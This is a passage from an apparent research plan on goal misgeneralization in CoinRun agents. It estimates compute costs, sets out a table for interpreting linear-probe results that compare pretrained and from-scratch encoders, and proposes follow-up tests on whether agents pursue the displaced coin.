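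With ten seeds for each combination, the experiment would need 4 × 7 × 10 = 280 training runs. Langosco and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours per run, so the total would be about 8,400 GPU-hours with their network and more with a large pretrained encoder. Behaviour cloning could take less compute. Kim and colleagues trained each CoinRun agent in about four hours on two newer GPUs, so 280 runs would take roughly 2,240 GPU-hours, not counting any compute for the experts that provide the demonstrations.

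### How to interpret the results

The table shows what different results would suggest when the coin is always at the end of the level in training. "Finds the coin" means that the probe on the encoder's output accurately predicts the coin's position.

| Probe | Behaviour with a displaced coin | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the coin only in the pretrained agent | Only the pretrained agent goes for the coin | The from-scratch agent lacked a usable representation |
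| Finds the coin in both agents | Both run to the end | Both represent the coin but don't act on it |
| Finds the coin only in the pretrained agent | Both run to the end | Pretraining supplied the representation, but this was not enough |
| Finds the coin in both agents | Only the pretrained agent goes for the coin | Pretraining changed the goal in some other way |

The first result in the table would still leave some doubt, because pretraining also changes how the encoder represents walls, obstacles and everything else. Another test could give the from-scratch agent the coin's position as an extra input. If it then pursued the coin as often as the pretrained agent, a missing representation of the coin would be a convincing explanation for the original difference between them. But it might not, since the agents in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid games had a separate channel for the cheese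 and still went to the corner.

Comparing the two probes would show where an agent loses information about the coin. If the coin is easy to decode from the encoder's output but not from the penultimate layer, the policy's own layers are discarding that information, and a better encoder would help little. If the probe on the encoder's output works for the frozen pretrained encoder but gets worse during fine-tuning, training on the game is degrading the encoder's representation of the coin, and keeping the encoder frozen may be better.

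The share of random levels that agents need before they pursue the coin provides another test. If from-scratch agents ignore the coin mainly because they have trouble recognizing it, pretrained agents should need a smaller share. If both need about the same share, the main obstacle is probably that the reward gives them too little reason to use the coin. Pretraining might also help only when training includes some random levels. It would then help agents learn faster from evidence about the intended goal, but it wouldn't lead them to choose that goal without such evidence.
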